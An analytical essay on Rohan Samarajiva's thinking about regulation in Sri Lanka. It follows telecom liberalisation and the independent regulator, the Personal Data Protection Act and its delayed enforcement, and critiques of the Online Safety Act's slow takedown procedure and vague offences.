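# Rohan Samarajiva on regulation, from telecom reform to AI governance

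## Competition and independent regulation in Sri Lanka's telecom reform

Rohan Samarajiva (born 1954) is a Sri Lankan communications scholar and former telecom regulator. He qualified as a lawyer, took his doctorate in Canada and taught at Ohio State University from 1987 to 2000, according to his curriculum vitae, LIRNEasia's *Rohan Samarajiva*. Near the end of that period he returned to Sri Lanka to run its telephone regulator, an appointment that Ohio State University's *Professor Takes Telecommunications Post in Sri Lanka* (1998) described as lasting 18 months. He then taught at Delft in the Netherlands, led a government unit on infrastructure reform in 2002–04, and in 2004 founded LIRNEasia, a Colombo think tank on digital policy, which he ran as chief executive until 2012 and still chairs. Samarajiva's own work on regulators began with telephones, and LIRNEasia has since moved into data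 protection, online content and AI.

Until the reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, most countries outside North America ran their telephones through a government department, often the post office. Under this arrangement, known as the PTT (post, telegraph and telephone) model, one state body made the policy, regulated the service and operated the network. In Samarajiva's view, governments generally did all three badly. Sri Lanka's shortage of phones became a problem after 1977, when the government opened the economy to trade and exporters found that they could not get a phone. In 1991 the country had 0.73 fixed lines for every 100 people, and customers of the state's telephone arm still waited an average of seven years for a phone in the 1990s.

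### Why competition comes first

Samarajiva set out his case most fully in *The Role of Competition in Institutional Reform of Telecommunications*, a paper published in 2000, soon after he left office. He divides telecom reform into three parts, which are reforming the incumbent (the established operator, usually a former state monopoly), letting competitors in, and setting up a regulator. He notes that most countries attempt all three but disagree about which matters most and which should come first.

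Sri Lanka carried out the three reforms in an untidy order. It separated telephones from the post in 1980, issued the first mobile licence in 1989, and turned the telephone department into a state corporation, Sri Lanka Telecom, in 1991. By 1995 four mobile companies were competing for what was widely seen as a small luxury market. The main change came in 1996, when the government licensed two firms, Suntel and Lanka Bell, to compete with the incumbent for ordinary fixed phones. Both used radio instead of wire for the last stretch to the house, a technique known as wireless local loop. In August 1997 the government sold 35% of Sri Lanka Telecom to NTT, Japan's state-controlled operator, for US$225 million and put NTT in charge of managing it.

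Samarajiva ranks competition first among the three parts, partly because it lowers prices and increases investment, but perhaps more because of its effect on the other two parts. Rivals force the incumbent to improve. They also discipline the regulator, because a firm that stands to lose from an arbitrary ruling will turn up at hearings and, if necessary, go to court. Once private firms have invested in networks, they will also fight any return to monopoly, which a new agency with underpaid staff probably couldn't prevent on its own. He also argues that no single company or ministry can predict where the technology is going, so it is safer to let several firms find out.

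His best evidence is the incumbent's behaviour. Its network grew by 14.68% a year in 1992–95 and by 31.97% a year in 1995–99. Over four years, a district with 100 lines would grow to about 173 lines at the earlier rate and 303 at the later one.

In 1996 the incumbent doubled its annual new connections, while Suntel and Lanka Bell, delayed by litigation, installed only 527 lines between them. That was too few to put much pressure on a national monopoly, and Samarajiva attributes the increase to the credible threat of competition. Earlier attempts to improve the company's performance, such as a separate subsidiary created in 1993 to speed up line installation, had failed. By the end of 1999 the country had 3.55 fixed lines per 100 people, nearly five times the 1991 figure, plus 1.35 mobile phones.

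He also wants competition before privatisation, an order Sri Lanka followed more or less by accident. The government had meant to sell part of the incumbent in 1988–89, but violent union opposition during a period of civil unrest forced it to retreat, so liberalisation went first. The coalition that took power in 1994 then had a free choice, and it licensed rivals before it sold shares in the incumbent.

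The reasoning behind that order is mostly about incentives. A buyer will pay more for a monopoly than for a company with competitors, so a finance ministry in need of cash has an incentive to promise protection from competition, and the new owner will then defend the monopoly it paid for. Samarajiva's commission had so much trouble getting the NTT-managed incumbent to comply with its decisions that he doubted anyone could have introduced competition after 1997. He answered the complaint that early competition lowers the sale price by saying that the US$225 million from NTT was less than the total foreign investment the sector had attracted, and that the state also collected a tax of about 18% on every phone bill.

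Incumbents often object that competitors will serve rich cities and leave the villages without phones. Samarajiva replied by pointing to the monopoly's own record. Even at the end of 1998, the incumbent had more lines in metropolitan Colombo than in the rest of the country combined. But he did not expect the market to fully serve rural areas on its own, so his commission offered every operator a subsidy of about US$750 for each new rural payphone, up to a cap in each district. That caution was sensible, because the new firms also concentrated on cities. The economists Jayasuriya and Knight-John (2002), in *Sri Lanka's Telecommunications Industry*, put about 75% of the wireless entrants' operations in urban areas.

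### What the regulator is for

In July 1991 Parliament passed the *Sri Lanka Telecommunications Act, No. 25 of 1991*, which separated policy, regulation and operation and made a single official, the director general of telecommunications, responsible for regulation. The Act gave this official considerable powers, but the office was an ordinary government department that paid even less than the incumbent operator and could not hire qualified people. It left many of the Act's provisions unused and did not enforce most licence conditions. The Act allowed public hearings from the start, but the regulator did not hold one until 1998.

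That is a failure of regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, money, skills and usable legal powers that a regulator needs to enforce its rules. The *Sri Lanka Telecommunications (Amendment) Act, No. 27 of 1996* was meant to fix this by replacing the single official with a five-member Telecommunications Regulatory Commission. The commission could collect licence fees and spend them on its own work, so it no longer depended on the Treasury for money. During Samarajiva's term, it recruited staff and, under a World Bank credit, raised its spending on consultants and training tenfold in 1998. It also won its first order against an operator for breaking a licence and made the incumbent compensate customers for late connections.

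Interconnection best shows why competition needs a regulator. It lets customers of one network call customers of another, and without it, a new phone company's customers can call almost nobody. The incumbent, which has nearly all the customers, can therefore stifle a rival by setting the terms. Sri Lanka's mobile firms had to pay the higher long-distance rate for every call they passed to the incumbent, even a local one, which was a worse deal than ordinary subscribers got. They could connect at only one place and had to bear the whole cost of the link. The incumbent paid them nothing for calls going the other way. These terms lasted until the commission changed them in 1999.

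The fight was harder with the two fixed rivals. In November 1998 the commission ruled that the incumbent must pay them about 12 US cents a minute for incoming international calls that ended on their networks. The commission had no reliable cost data, so it used European, American and International Telecommunication Union rates as benchmarks. The incumbent kept to the old arrangement and went to court, and only later agreed to comply while the case continued.

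This kind of regulation is *ex ante*, meaning it sets rules before harm occurs, whereas ordinary competition law mostly punishes abuse afterwards. It is also sector-specific, so one agency learns one industry. In *Why Regulate?* (2001), a set of slides for a symposium of regulators, Samarajiva gave several reasons for it. One is that liberalised telecom markets settle into a handful of large firms and never reach the textbook "nirvana" of perfect competition, so somebody has to apply competition principles in advance. Another is that a regulator can design incentives, such as interconnection rates that make rural service worth providing.

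The reason Samarajiva stresses most for independent regulation is that it protects investors. In *Why change?*, a later set of slides, he explains that a phone company's costs are mostly sunk. Once the cables are in the ground, the owner will keep running them as long as revenue covers day-to-day costs, even if the original investment is never recovered. Governments know this, and voters like cheap calls, so governments are tempted to hold prices below the full cost. Samarajiva calls this administrative expropriation. Investors who fear it stay away, demand very high returns, or ask for a monopoly.

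He was still teaching the doctrine sixteen years later, when he opened a course in Myanmar's capital in September 2017 with a talk titled *Rationale for ex-ante, sector-specific regulation*. Close to 30 officials had signed up, the core staff of a regulator that Myanmar was about to create, according to LIRNEasia's *Nay Pyi Taw, 2013 and 2017* (2017). LIRNEasia's *Regulation under constrained capacity* (2021), a paper about the same planned agency, also treats ex ante, sector-specific regulation as a requirement of successful reform "under present market and technological conditions". Most of its advice is about how to regulate with very few trained people. It recommends part-time commissioners from inside the country, perhaps a foreign chief executive, and funding from a regulatory fee, because a government that controls the budget can pressure the agency.

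An independent regulator, in this tradition, is a public agency that applies sector rules at a distance from both the ministry and the firms. Samarajiva never thought the distance from government could be complete. He pictures the agency as a low-lying island of good governance, with legal independence as the dike around it and legitimacy as the constant repair work. By legitimacy he means that the people who can affect the agency accept its existence and its power, whatever the statute says. *Meeting the challenge of legitimacy* (2007) advises regulators to spend scarce staff time on problems with a high yield, such as interconnection, or on problems the public can easily understand, which interconnection is not, and to win and publicize the results.

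Samarajiva used India as a cautionary example. Its telecom regulator was expert and active, but the incumbent operator was a government department that helped make policy, and there was still little competition. The regulator had also come to seem more concerned with competition than with villages and consumers. The government broke it up in early 2000, less than three years after creating it.

### Rules that came too early

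Even when ex ante rules are necessary, they can come too soon or lock in the wrong thing. Sri Lanka's government let firms choose their equipment, and the mobile companies used three different standards, but its licences and policy divided the industry into fixed phones, mobile phones and data. This division assumed that a mobile phone was a toy for the rich and that data and voice were different things. By the end of 1999 there was one mobile for every 2.63 fixed lines, and people in remote places were wiring mobile phones to antennas and using them as house phones. Meanwhile, the licences for wireless fixed phones still required the phone to stay attached to the premises.

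The government's promises to NTT did more damage. In the 1997 agreements, it undertook to issue no new wireline licences, and "no other license" for international telephone service, before 5 August 2002. It also guaranteed tariff increases. Knight-John wrote in a 2001 article, *Liberalization & Privatization of Utilities and the Case for Effective Regulation*, that the commission had no part in the decision to include the exclusivity clause.

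International phone calls were ceasing to be distinct from data traffic. Three data companies with older licences for "enhanced voice services" could carry calls abroad as data, and they began selling Suntel and Lanka Bell a cheaper route out of the country. The incumbent said this broke its monopoly, but the data companies replied that their licences predated the privatisation. According to Jayasuriya and Knight-John, the courts found that the incumbent had not established even a prima facie case for a monopoly, and one operator took the government to international arbitration for US$200 million.

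Samarajiva concluded from this that the regulator needed more discretion, so that it could deal with merging technologies as they merged. He attached a condition: "discretion cannot be given without accountability and cannot be sustained without legitimacy." He also understood that governments keep writing rigid promises into licences because investors who do not trust the regulator to be fair want everything in writing.

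Samarajiva was torn about when to set interconnection terms. Australia had set the basic terms before its new competitor entered. Sri Lanka laid down broad principles for the fixed-line rivals and left the rest to negotiation, and the two sides then read the vague wording in opposite ways. Even so, he did not recommend deciding every detail beforehand, because the incumbent is the only company involved at that stage and will shape the rules, and some details depend on networks nobody has built yet. He settled on clear general guidelines first, then mediation, and then terms based on international practice if the parties still could not agree.

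Samarajiva's call for discretion is in some tension with LIRNEasia's advice for Myanmar, which was to reduce discretion and set default outcomes. Capacity probably explains most of the difference, since an agency with hardly any trained staff cannot use wide powers well. Samarajiva also did not want discretion everywhere. In *Sri Lanka's telecommunications commitments under GATS* (2007), a paper on the country's trade-treaty obligations, he endorsed removing most discretion from market entry, so that any firm meeting published criteria could enter unless it needed a scarce resource such as radio spectrum.

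The same paper partly excuses the NTT deal, because Sri Lanka was fighting a civil war in 1997, with massive terrorist attacks on commercial targets, and any buyer was bound to ask for guarantees. The government later announced that it would open the international market, and then offered shares in the incumbent to the public in December 2002. The offering succeeded where two earlier attempts had failed. The market opened in 2003, and most international calls fell to between 10% and 20% of their monopoly price. The successful offering is decent evidence that investors will buy into a competitive market, but it doesn't show what NTT would have paid in 1997 without the promise.

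### How well the case holds up

Samarajiva helped to run the reforms he was assessing, as he says in the 2000 paper. In 2023 he defended telecom privatisation against national-security objections, as the President's Media Division reported, and he sat on the committee for selling the state's remaining stake. His involvement is a reason to check his numbers against other people's.

The rough picture still holds. Knight-John, who worked at Sri Lanka's Institute of Policy Studies, agrees that competition should come before privatisation. She gives the incumbent's earlier growth rate as 12.88%, not 14.68%. At that rate the network would grow to 1.62 times its size over four years, which would make the later acceleration look slightly larger.

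The cause of this growth is harder to establish, because the 31.97% a year that Samarajiva credits to competition also covers a change of management. NTT cannot have caused the 1996 jump, since it arrived in 1997. But the government was already preparing the sale in 1996, when it converted the incumbent into a company, and managers who expected a private owner had their own reason to hurry. Jayasuriya and Knight-John put fixed lines at 1.8 per 100 people in 1997 and 3.5 in 1999, so about three-fifths of the rise since 1991 came in the two years after the sale. The incumbent's new connections rose from 72,457 in 1997 to 143,075 in 1998, an improvement they associate with privatisation.

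The government also let the incumbent raise its domestic revenue by 25% in each of 1998 and 1999, 20% in 2000 and 15% in each of the next two years. Compounded, this comes to about 148%, the increase NTT had secured in its agreement. Knowing that its charges would rise made each new line worth more to the company. International rates fell in exchange, but few households could dial abroad, and Jayasuriya and Knight-John had little doubt that most consumers lost overall. They also suspected the three fixed operators of tacitly following one another's prices, while mobile prices, with four companies competing, were falling by 18% to 20% a year in real terms. Adding two competitors seems to have sped up the building of fixed lines without making them cheap.

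Fernando, Alam and Coghill (2006), in *The effectiveness of the telecommunications regulatory regime*, examined the range, price and quality of service after liberalisation and judged the regulatory commission's interventions "only partially successful". They reported controversy over the commission's independence, impartiality and capability. They concluded that the regulatory model had failed to create favourable market conditions and that Sri Lanka still needed a better one.

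In *Regulation and FDI*, Samarajiva answered Fernando (2006), a companion paper that blamed the commission for attracting too little foreign investment. He accepted most of the complaints against the agency but rejected the "broadbrush criticism" and Fernando's measure of performance. He said Fernando had not adjusted the investment figures for the size of the economy, and that Sri Lanka had drawn three times as much per person as India. He added that attracting investors was another agency's job. He is persuasive on investment, but he does not answer the charge about independence.

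Samarajiva prefers to judge results by comparison rather than by absolute standards, but comparisons don't always favour Sri Lanka. An earlier critic, the former telecommunications director K.K. Gunawardene, had compared Sri Lanka's results with Britain's. In the comments on LIRNEasia's *Anti reform article* (2004), the telecom scholar Bill Melody objected that the fair comparison was with Britain during its own reforms, in 1984–90, when coverage grew far more slowly. Melody also conceded that Sri Lanka's figures looked good partly because the service had been so bad to begin with. Samarajiva himself urged his audiences to consider Pakistan. In 2001 Sri Lanka had 3.56 mobile phones per 100 people and Pakistan had 0.56. By the end of 2006, after reforms in 2002–03, Pakistan had 31.07 and Sri Lanka had 27.10, even though Pakistan's income per head was about half of Sri Lanka's. That fits his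 view that open markets drive growth, but it makes Sri Lanka look less like a model.

The critics have the stronger case on independence. The 1996 law made the ministry's top civil servant the commission's chairman. Samarajiva described the part-time members as having security of tenure, but *Regulatory Impact Assessment in Sri Lanka* (Knight-John, Jayasinghe and Perumal, 2004) lists both appointment and removal as matters for the minister, and rates the enforcement of several licence obligations as poor. In January 2006, according to The Sunday Times' *TRC DG's post*, the president took the commission away from the responsible minister without giving a reason, and the director general stepped down after three weeks in the job. The commission also failed to implement the interconnection rules that the government had published in 2003. Samarajiva warned that this left the country open to arbitration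 under its trade commitments. He had already written in 2000, when his old agency was under pressure from a finance ministry that wanted a high price for its shares, that the best hope for the reforms lay with the competitors and their lawsuits.

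## Sri Lanka's data protection law and the limits of its regulator

Sri Lanka's telecom regulator dealt with a handful of licensed companies, but a data protection regulator has to deal with nearly every organisation that keeps information about people, from ministries and hospitals to a shop that lists its customers in a spreadsheet. Parliament provided for such a regulator in March 2022, when it passed the Personal Data Protection Act, No. 9 of 2022 (the PDPA). A briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, *Sri Lanka Becomes the First South Asian Country To Pass Comprehensive Privacy* (2022), called the Act the first comprehensive privacy law in South Asia. Three months before the vote, Samarajiva had warned that the country would probably not pay to enforce it. The Act's main duties are not due to take effect until 1 January 2027.

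### What the Act requires

The PDPA follows the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Both laws regulate "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, meaning any information that can identify someone directly or indirectly. A controller must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later use it in a way that conflicts with them. It also needs a legal ground, such as consent, performing a contract or controlling a disease. Once the purpose is served, the controller may keep the data in identifiable form only for uses such as archives and research.

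Individuals can have their data corrected, withdraw their consent and ask for erasure. If software alone makes a decision with an irreversible and continuous impact on their legal rights, they can ask for a review. Controllers must report data breaches and, in some cases, appoint a data protection officer. The Act also covers foreign organisations that sell to people in Sri Lanka or monitor their behaviour there, as DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Sri Lanka* explains.

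A new Data Protection Authority has to implement the Act. The Act leaves many details to rules, such as how to report a breach, and the authority must write those rules first. It must then handle complaints, investigate ministries as well as companies, and pursue firms that have no office in the country. For this it needs lawyers, engineers and some independence from the government. According to *Data Governance Framework*, a LIRNEasia report by Natesan and Rajapakse (2025), an early draft would have given the job to a body "controlled by the government", but the drafters removed those words. A board of directors runs the authority instead.

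The Central Bank first proposed the law, according to *Data Protection Legislation*, a page by the state's ICT Agency (ICTA). Drafting began in January 2019 under Jayantha Fernando, the agency's legal adviser. Samarajiva chaired that agency in 2018–19, so he was not a complete outsider. The Morning reported in *Data protection bill further delayed* that the drafting committee also included staff of two mobile operators, Mobitel and Dialog.

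LIRNEasia submitted written comments on the proposed framework in July 2019 and later evaluated their effect on the Act in a report listed in its *General Data Protection Regulation Archives*. LIRNEasia was assessing its own influence, and others also pressed their views over several rounds of consultation. The text changed between drafts, but LIRNEasia did not necessarily cause the changes it wanted.

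### A law to suit the country

Samarajiva made his main argument in *Implications of data protection bill for individuals, businesses and innovation* (Daily FT, 2021) and also signed a shorter version for Indian readers, *Lessons India Can Draw From Sri Lanka's Efforts With Data Protection Legislation* (The Wire). He argues that Sri Lanka writes good laws but seldom implements them well, so the best law is the one "most appropriate for the local conditions", even if a lawyer could design a better one on paper. He thinks an under-resourced regulator would probably manage "little more than ticking the boxes" to satisfy the European Union.

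Samarajiva cited a New York Times report that every European data protection authority except those of Germany, Italy and the UK had an annual budget below €25 million. Many were short of technical staff and slow to answer complaints. He took €25 million, over five billion rupees, as the minimum for an efficient authority, and doubted that Sri Lanka's Treasury would provide even a fraction of it.

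The €25 million figure is a poor guide to what Sri Lanka's authority needs. Only three large countries exceeded it, and Sri Lanka has about 22 million people and much lower salaries. Samarajiva could have made his point without the figure, though, because an authority that depends on the Treasury can run short of money at almost any price level.

That dependence partly follows from the drafters' decision, which he welcomed, to drop an earlier registration requirement. The change spared thousands of small firms the paperwork. European-style laws usually make every controller register, often for a fee, and in many countries the fees help to pay for the regulator. Licence fees did the same for Sri Lanka's telecom commission, and LIRNEasia recommended a similar arrangement for Myanmar. Samarajiva noted that the data authority would have no such income, but he did not suggest a replacement. Charging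 a fee only to large controllers might have raised money for the authority without burdening small firms.

He also thought the law's duties were too heavy. A cake supplier who keeps customers' birthdays and addresses in a spreadsheet would need a qualified data protection officer. Informed consent had been a core principle since 1980, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its guidelines, before mobile phones left trails of data. Hardly anyone reads consent notices, so a company can satisfy the law by putting broad wording into its contracts.

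Researchers, however, can't name their purposes in advance, because they are looking for new uses. LIRNEasia had used phone companies' call records, with identities disguised, to study where poor people live and how parts of Colombo were turning from homes into offices. Samarajiva feared that strict purpose rules would close off such data to everyone except the companies that hold it and their contractors. The bill did make exceptions for research, but he considered them too narrow. LIRNEasia had an obvious interest in the matter. He also blamed restricted access to data for Europe's lag in AI, but offered no evidence to separate that from other possible causes, such as the supply of investment.

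His complaint about automated decisions is weaker. If a company uses software alone to draw up a shortlist from 300 job applications, a rejected applicant may be able to demand a review, but not if a junior clerk draws it up, even though the software may be more objective. Samarajiva read this as a requirement to explain the software, and cited Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who asked whether anyone could explain step by step how she picks out her spouse in a photograph. But the right Samarajiva describes is to a review, and a manager could read the application again without explaining the software.

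### Global companies and local storage

In a September 2022 keynote at a University of Sydney conference, Samarajiva asked whether countries in the Global South can effectively regulate global tech companies, and whether they should try (Samarajiva, 2022, *Talk on the asymmetric relationships between nation states & global tech companies*). He also asked why they should take the GDPR as a model when it is "not fully enforceable even in Europe".

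In his 2021 articles, Samarajiva noted that the bill arguably made Google a controller under Sri Lankan law, because Google Maps works out traffic speeds from the movements of millions of phones. But Google does not need an office in Colombo to offer maps there. When Nepal tried to make global internet companies register, they ignored it. Samarajiva expected these companies to withdraw their services if Sri Lanka pressed them to obey rules they found impossible. The bill gave citizens rights against them, but enforcement was, in his words, "a problem left for the future".

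This is mostly an argument about bargaining power. A company that earns little in a country loses little by leaving, but its users there lose a service they rely on. Small countries needn't give up on regulating, though. A rule that many countries share is cheaper for a global company to follow than one that applies only in Sri Lanka, which is a reason to stay fairly close to the GDPR.

Samarajiva's strongest objection was to data localisation, a requirement to store or process data inside the country. Data protection is meant to prevent misuse, and a badly run server in Colombo can leak as easily as one abroad. Section 26 of the 2021 bill required public authorities to process personal data in Sri Lanka, except for certain categories of data sent to countries that a minister had declared "adequate". Public authorities included majority state-owned companies, so the national airline could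 not have used Amazon's or Google's cloud services. It would have had to choose among a few local data centres. Samarajiva considered these worse value, and they would have had little reason to improve. He expected the minister to make adequacy decisions for political reasons, if at all.

He had held this view for some time. In remarks about a Google internet project, reproduced in LIRNEasia's *national sovereignty Archives*, he called himself "no fan of outmoded notions of national sovereignty". Medine also argues in *Data Localization* that such rules hurt smaller economies most, because they cut off access to international cloud services that are often more efficient and secure. Africa at LSE's *Digital sovereignty is now the big goal for small states* (2025) is more sympathetic to sovereignty, defining it as a country's ability to shape its own digital path, which need not involve local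 storage.

### The case for the European model

Jayantha Fernando, who led the drafting, denied that the law would hold back business. In the Daily FT's *Data protection law will not stifle innovation*, he said it would not harm start-ups or rely on high penalties, and it gave citizens a new set of rights. Samarajiva writes less about those rights than about the law's costs. He accepts that stolen passwords and medical records can do serious harm, and that companies hide breaches to protect their reputations. Without a law, the victims may never find out. The government was also planning a digital identity scheme and had used contact tracing during the pandemic, so the state was collecting more data about everyone. The Center for Global Development's *Why Data Protection Matters for Development* describes a data protection regime as a foundation on which many governments build the rest of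 their digital rules.

The trade argument rests on a different kind of adequacy decision, in which the European Union certifies that another country's law protects data well enough for European data to flow there freely. Sri Lanka's outsourcing firms lobbied for a GDPR-style law, hoping to win this status. Samarajiva thought the drafters had listened too closely to a low-skill industry, at the expense of AI companies that did not exist yet and so could not lobby. The GDPR also allows transfers under standard contract clauses, so Sri Lankan firms can handle European data without an adequacy decision, though Samarajiva wrote as though they could not. Adequacy would save them paperwork and perhaps win them customers, which is a smaller benefit than either side suggested.

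Others have shared his doubts about copying Europe. A round table of about 30 experts, summarised in the Center for Global Development's *Are Current Models of Data Protection Fit for Purpose*, concluded that countries need to find their own approach. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank critical of EU regulation, argues that governments copy European rules largely because they fear losing access to the European market. Even if that is right, it may be sensible for a small exporter to adopt the rules. Samarajiva never set out his alternative law in full. His articles make clear which duties he would loosen, but they are much less clear about what would protect people in their place.

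### What happened after 2022

WilmerHale had expected the Act to take effect gradually from the start of 2023. The part that creates the authority came into force on 17 July 2023, and the parts on its staff and finances followed on 1 December, according to DLA Piper. The main duties were to start on 18 March 2025. The government postponed them to give organisations more time to comply and published a bill to amend the Act the same month, as Legal Era's *The Personal Data Protection Act of Sri Lanka* reported.

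A government notice of 22 July 2026 then set 1 January 2027 as the date for parts of the Act to take effect. According to the Daily FT's *Data protection compliance regime takes effect on 1 Jan. 2027* (2026), the notice covers the sections on the Act's scope and its relation to other laws, Part I on lawful processing and Part III on controllers' duties. The article does not mention Part II, which contains the rights to erasure and to a review of automated decisions. Companies may therefore have to meet their duties before individuals can use those rights. As of early December 2026, the authority is more than three years old and still has none of the main duties to enforce.

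Samarajiva predicted weak enforcement, and the delay does not confirm his forecast because there has been nothing to enforce. Some delay is also normal. The European Union allowed two years between adopting the GDPR and applying it, although Sri Lanka will have taken almost five. The 2022 economic crisis left the government and businesses short of money, and the decision to rewrite parts of the Act added to the delay.

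The rewriting of the Act supports Samarajiva better than the delay does, because lawmakers had evidently come to doubt rules that he had called too complicated to use. The Act as passed had already removed state-owned companies from the definition of a public authority. The 2025 bill proposed to exclude public corporations too, and to drop the requirement for a minister to rule on which foreign countries protect data adequately. Natesan and Rajapakse, writing for the think tank Samarajiva chairs, welcomed that last change.

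Jayantha Fernando, who led the drafting of the law, now partly agrees with Samarajiva about funding. By then a member of the authority's board, he told Natesan and Rajapakse that it needed to be a "revenue-generating body". They found that penalties go to the government's general account and that the authority has no specific fund. DLA Piper does list a fund among the provisions in force, but it would not help much if only the Treasury paid into it.

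Skills are also scarce. In August 2026 the authority issued a circular on how the public sector should apply the Act. In response, *A circular can appoint a Data Protection Officer* (2026), a column in the Daily FT, argued that a circular can create a title without providing the skill to use it well. A title without that skill is close to the box-ticking Samarajiva had in mind, although one column is weak evidence about a whole public service.

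Sri Lanka's right to information law is a better test, because it has been in force since 2017. An international index ranks it fourth in the world, yet a 2023 study cited by Natesan and Rajapakse found that over 70% of ministries had put less than 40% of the required information online. The government moved most of the trained information officers to other posts, and the commission gets its money through the Media Ministry. This looks very much like the good law and poor implementation that Samarajiva described. But a weak regulator can apparently still achieve something, if slowly. The share of public bodies that researchers rated moderately satisfactory rose from 6% in 2017 to 35% in 2024, and the commission has won important cases in court.

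The two laws may also conflict. The information law requires public bodies to keep records for at least 10 or 12 years, while the PDPA lets them keep personal data only as long as they need it. The Court of Appeal has upheld an order to disclose officials' salaries, which are also personal data. Jayantha Fernando promised extensive talks with the information commissioners about such conflicts, but Natesan and Rajapakse found that the postponement had put the talks on hold.

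## The Online Safety Act and the regulation of social media

Sri Lanka's data protection authority has had little to enforce. The Online Safety Act, No. 9 of 2024, by contrast, created a long list of offences, but by October 2025 nobody had set up the five-member commission that was meant to act on them. Samarajiva had argued since 2023 that its procedure would be too slow to help victims, and by 2025 he wanted to abolish it.

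### What the Act prohibits and how it passed

Most of the offences concern false statements. Section 12 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread a falsehood that endangers public order, public health or national security, or that stirs up "ill-will and hostility" between groups. Other sections cover false statements that provoke riots, disturb religious assemblies or outrage religious feelings. Section 20 covers harassment by publishing someone's private information. The other offences include online cheating, child abuse and making bots to commit an offence, as the lawyer Ashwini Natesan sets out in LIRNEasia's *Suggested Amendments to the Online Safety Act No 09 of 2024* (2025).

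The government at the time said the country needed the law to deal with online fraud, abuse and false statements that affect national security, according to Reuters' *Sri Lanka parliament passes bill to regulate online content* (2024). It also cited child abuse and data theft, as Ada Derana's *Online Safety Bill passed in Parliament* (2024) reported. The main opposition thought the real aim was to stifle dissent before that year's presidential election.

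The public never learned who wrote the first draft of the bill. According to The Sunday Times' *Amendments to Online Safety Act in progress*, the Public Security Ministry reportedly inherited it "in some shape", and the minister, Tiran Alles, then had private lawyers work on it. Opponents filed 45 petitions against the bill in the Supreme Court, which recommended 31 amendments, The Morning reported.

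Parliament then moved quickly. An oversight committee approved the bill on 22 January 2024, although opposition members asked for more time to study it, according to Parliament of Sri Lanka's *SOC on Media, Youth, Heritage and New Citizen approves the Online Safety* (2024). The Speaker said in Sri Lanka Mirror's *Speakers Statement* (2024) that members received the amendments the next morning, when the debate was already scheduled to begin. They passed the bill on 24 January by a margin of 46 votes. The opposition politician M.A. Sumanthiran returned to the Supreme Court, arguing that the final text left out several of the changes the court had required.

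### Why speed matters

Samarajiva gave two talks on the bill in October 2023, *Implications of "Online Safety" Bill* and, a week later, *Lessons from Sri Lanka's ongoing effort to criminalize online expression*. He began the second by explaining how social media differs from newspapers. A government that objects to a newspaper article can go to the editor, but social media has millions of potential publishers and no gatekeepers. Only a few of those publishers will ever reach millions of people, but when a post does spread widely, other users keep it circulating even if the author deletes it. He concluded that false and similar content does harm mainly because it spreads so fast, and that "quick takedown is the appropriate response".

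This applies better to a rumour that could start a riot than to some other kinds of online harm. An intimate photograph can hurt someone years later, when an employer finds it. But that victim also wants it removed as soon as possible, so speed is a fair test of a law that promises safety.

The procedure in the 2023 bill does badly on that test. Suppose that at noon on Monday a woman in Kandy sees a post falsely accusing a shopkeeper of poisoning food. A hundred people have seen it so far, and its audience doubles every six hours. She can complain to the commission orally, in writing or electronically, giving the post's web address and whatever she knows about the author. One of the commission's information officers records the complaint. If the commission thinks there is enough material, its officers investigate without giving the author a hearing.

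Suppose they finish in a day, which would be fast. At noon on Tuesday the commission sends the author a notice, and he has 24 hours to stop the post from circulating. He ignores it. On Wednesday the commission sends a second notice to the platform or the internet provider, which has 24 hours, until noon on Thursday, to remove the post or block it in Sri Lanka. By then the audience has doubled 12 times and about 410,000 people have seen the post. If the platform had removed it six hours after the complaint, 200 people would have seen it.

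Real posts slow down as they run out of new readers, so assuming steady doubling exaggerates the difference. Even so, a post that peaks on its first day will have done most of its damage before the author's deadline expires. Samarajiva estimated that a stop order would take three to four days to work "under optimum conditions", and longer if many people complained. The bill also had no remedy for copies, because its notices applied to the person who communicated the statement and the place where it appeared. People who had passed it on could keep sharing it.

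The alternative was to go to a magistrate, which was slower still. The magistrate would issue a conditional order against the author, the platform or the provider. If the person served did not appear within seven days, the order became final, and the court had two weeks to complete a hearing. This route at least involved a magistrate from the start. On the commission's route, a court became involved only at the end, when someone had disobeyed a directive and faced up to five years in prison or a fine of up to one million rupees. The court would then decide whether the person had obeyed, without reviewing the commission's view of the post. The Act kept both routes, as sections 23 and 24.

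Singapore has a similar law, and Samarajiva used it to show what Sri Lanka lacked. Singapore's office for online falsehoods is part of a well-funded regulator with highly paid staff, and ministers screen complaints before they reach it. Sri Lanka proposed to let anyone complain to a new body without this screening. This is again a problem of regulatory capacity, although Singapore's solution has a drawback, since ministers decide which falsehoods the office takes up.

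### Vague offences

The bill defined a false statement as one "known or believed by its maker to be incorrect or untrue", made especially with intent to deceive. Samarajiva called this a subjective test and said it was unclear how anyone would interpret it. Singapore's test is whether the statement is false or misleading and a reasonable person would take it as fact. The Sri Lankan wording better protects people who make honest mistakes, but it requires the commission to determine what an author believed without hearing from the author. It is also poorly suited to viral content, because many people who spread a rumour believe it.

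The harassment offence has a similar weakness. California and the United Kingdom have narrow laws against "revenge porn", the sharing of private sexual images to cause distress. Sri Lanka's bill covered any information that a person "may reasonably expect to remain private" and counted creating an "offensive environment" as harassment. It exempted information that might be evidence of a crime, but voters may also want to know about a politician's lawful conduct.

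Samarajiva had two explanations for why a law meant to take down content would do it so slowly. One was incompetence, made worse by a lack of consultation and a belief that the solution had to be a law. The other was that the law was deliberately vague. If nobody can tell what is allowed, writers, sharers, platforms and internet providers will all censor themselves to be safe. He accepted that this would reduce harmful content, but thought it would also considerably damage the discussion a democracy needs. He had no direct evidence of anyone's intentions, and didn't choose between the two explanations.

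Samarajiva was less charitable two years later in *What to do about Online Safety Act?* (2025), a Daily FT article in which he and Sachini Ranasinghe looked at who had used the law. The government had promoted it as protection for women whose partners harassed them with intimate photos and videos, and the two admitted that they had first read section 20 that way too. But all the complainants who had gone to magistrates were men in positions of power, and all but one had been engaged in politics. Sri Lanka no longer has a criminal defamation law, and Samarajiva and Ranasinghe called the Act a "devious attempt" to give politicians a substitute.

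They counted six cases. A court had dismissed one on preliminary objections, and the other five were still running. The first case was meant to suppress a story about a presidential candidate's private life but gave it wider publicity. They concluded that "the Act is a failure" if the aim is prompt takedown.

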